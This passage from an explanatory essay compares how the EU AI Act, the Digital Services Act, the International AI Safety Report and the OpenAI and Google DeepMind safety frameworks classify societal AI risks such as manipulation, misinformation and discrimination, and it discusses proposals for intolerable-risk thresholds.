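The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" instead. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) quotes the Act's definition, under which the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.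 An explanatory passage in the Act mentions damage to democratic processes, disinformation and harmful bias.

This definition is broader than "existential risk factor" because a model could pose a systemic risk without making any catastrophe more likely. The Act doesn't require the possible collapse of a whole system, which is what "systemic risk" usually means in finance. The definition is also narrower in one respect, since it covers only general-purpose AI models. Robodebt didn't use one, so it would not have qualified however many people it harmed.

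Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents and identified 13 kinds of systemic risk, with separate categories for democracy, discrimination and information. They aimed to describe the risks researchers discuss without judging how plausible each one is, so a separate category is not evidence that a harm is large.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations in ways that could undermine democracy. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination in the main list. The final version mentions non-discrimination among the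 matters developers should consider when looking for further risks.

European law treats discrimination mainly as a matter of individual rights. Equality and data protection laws already applied to the Dutch tax office. The AI Act adds duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including many used to choose staff or decide on benefits. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for most such systems. An applicant rejected by biased software can rely on these laws without showing that the software threatens society.

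The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks their services create at least once a year. These include risks to elections, public debate and the right not to suffer discrimination. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks. The duty covers false stories written by people as well as those made with AI, which makes sense if the harm depends mostly on how many people see them.

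The Digital Services Act also gives the European Commission a limited emergency power. During a serious threat to public security or health, it can require the largest platforms to reduce their contribution to the threat, initially for no more than three months. The time limit partly addresses the concern about emergency powers, although public debate could still change a great deal in that time.

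The International AI Safety Report, which provides scientific advice to governments, classifies these harms in yet another way. The 2026 edition places influence and manipulation among malicious uses, together with cyberattacks, while its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition discussed bias as a malfunction. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and has no separate section on bias.

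### Company frameworks and proposed thresholds

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs with the most severe risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe harm from its models, OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address the problem through rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

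Under the revised framework, a risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could already do, and if its effects are either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual loss of trust would have difficulty meeting these criteria because it is hard to measure and has many older causes. It also isn't sudden, so it would have to be irremediable to qualify. The criteria are much better suited to a model that helps somebody build a weapon than to the accumulative hypothesis.

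Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, if severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Persuasion experiments only partly test whether a model meets this threshold, because most of the effect on opinions faded and participants were not making high-stakes decisions. Neither company's 2025 framework set a threshold for discrimination.

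At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) criticise company frameworks for focusing on what models can do and leaving out harms such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. They include discrimination and manipulation among the risks that need such limits, and misinformation is one of their three case studies. They say AI-generated misinformation already undermines social trust but has arguably not yet reached an intolerable level.

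They recommend comparing a model's effect with what would happen without it, estimating both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and leaving a margin for error. Suppose a government will not accept more than a 1% yearly chance that false information stops 100,000 people from evacuating during a disaster. Its experts might be wrong by a factor of two, so it sets a working limit of 0.5%. If they estimate the chance at 0.3% without a new model and 0.6% with it, the developer has to add safeguards before release because 0.6% exceeds the working limit, even though it is below 1%.

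The 0.3% and 0.6% are hard to estimate. A developer can test how persuasive a model is, but the chance that people stay in their homes also depends on which platforms carry the false story, how many residents see it, and whether they trust the local authority. Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds and would err on the side of safety when data is limited. But the same model might correct rumours during the disaster. If it persuaded more people to leave than it misled into staying, a limit that counted only the harm would make the evacuation less successful.
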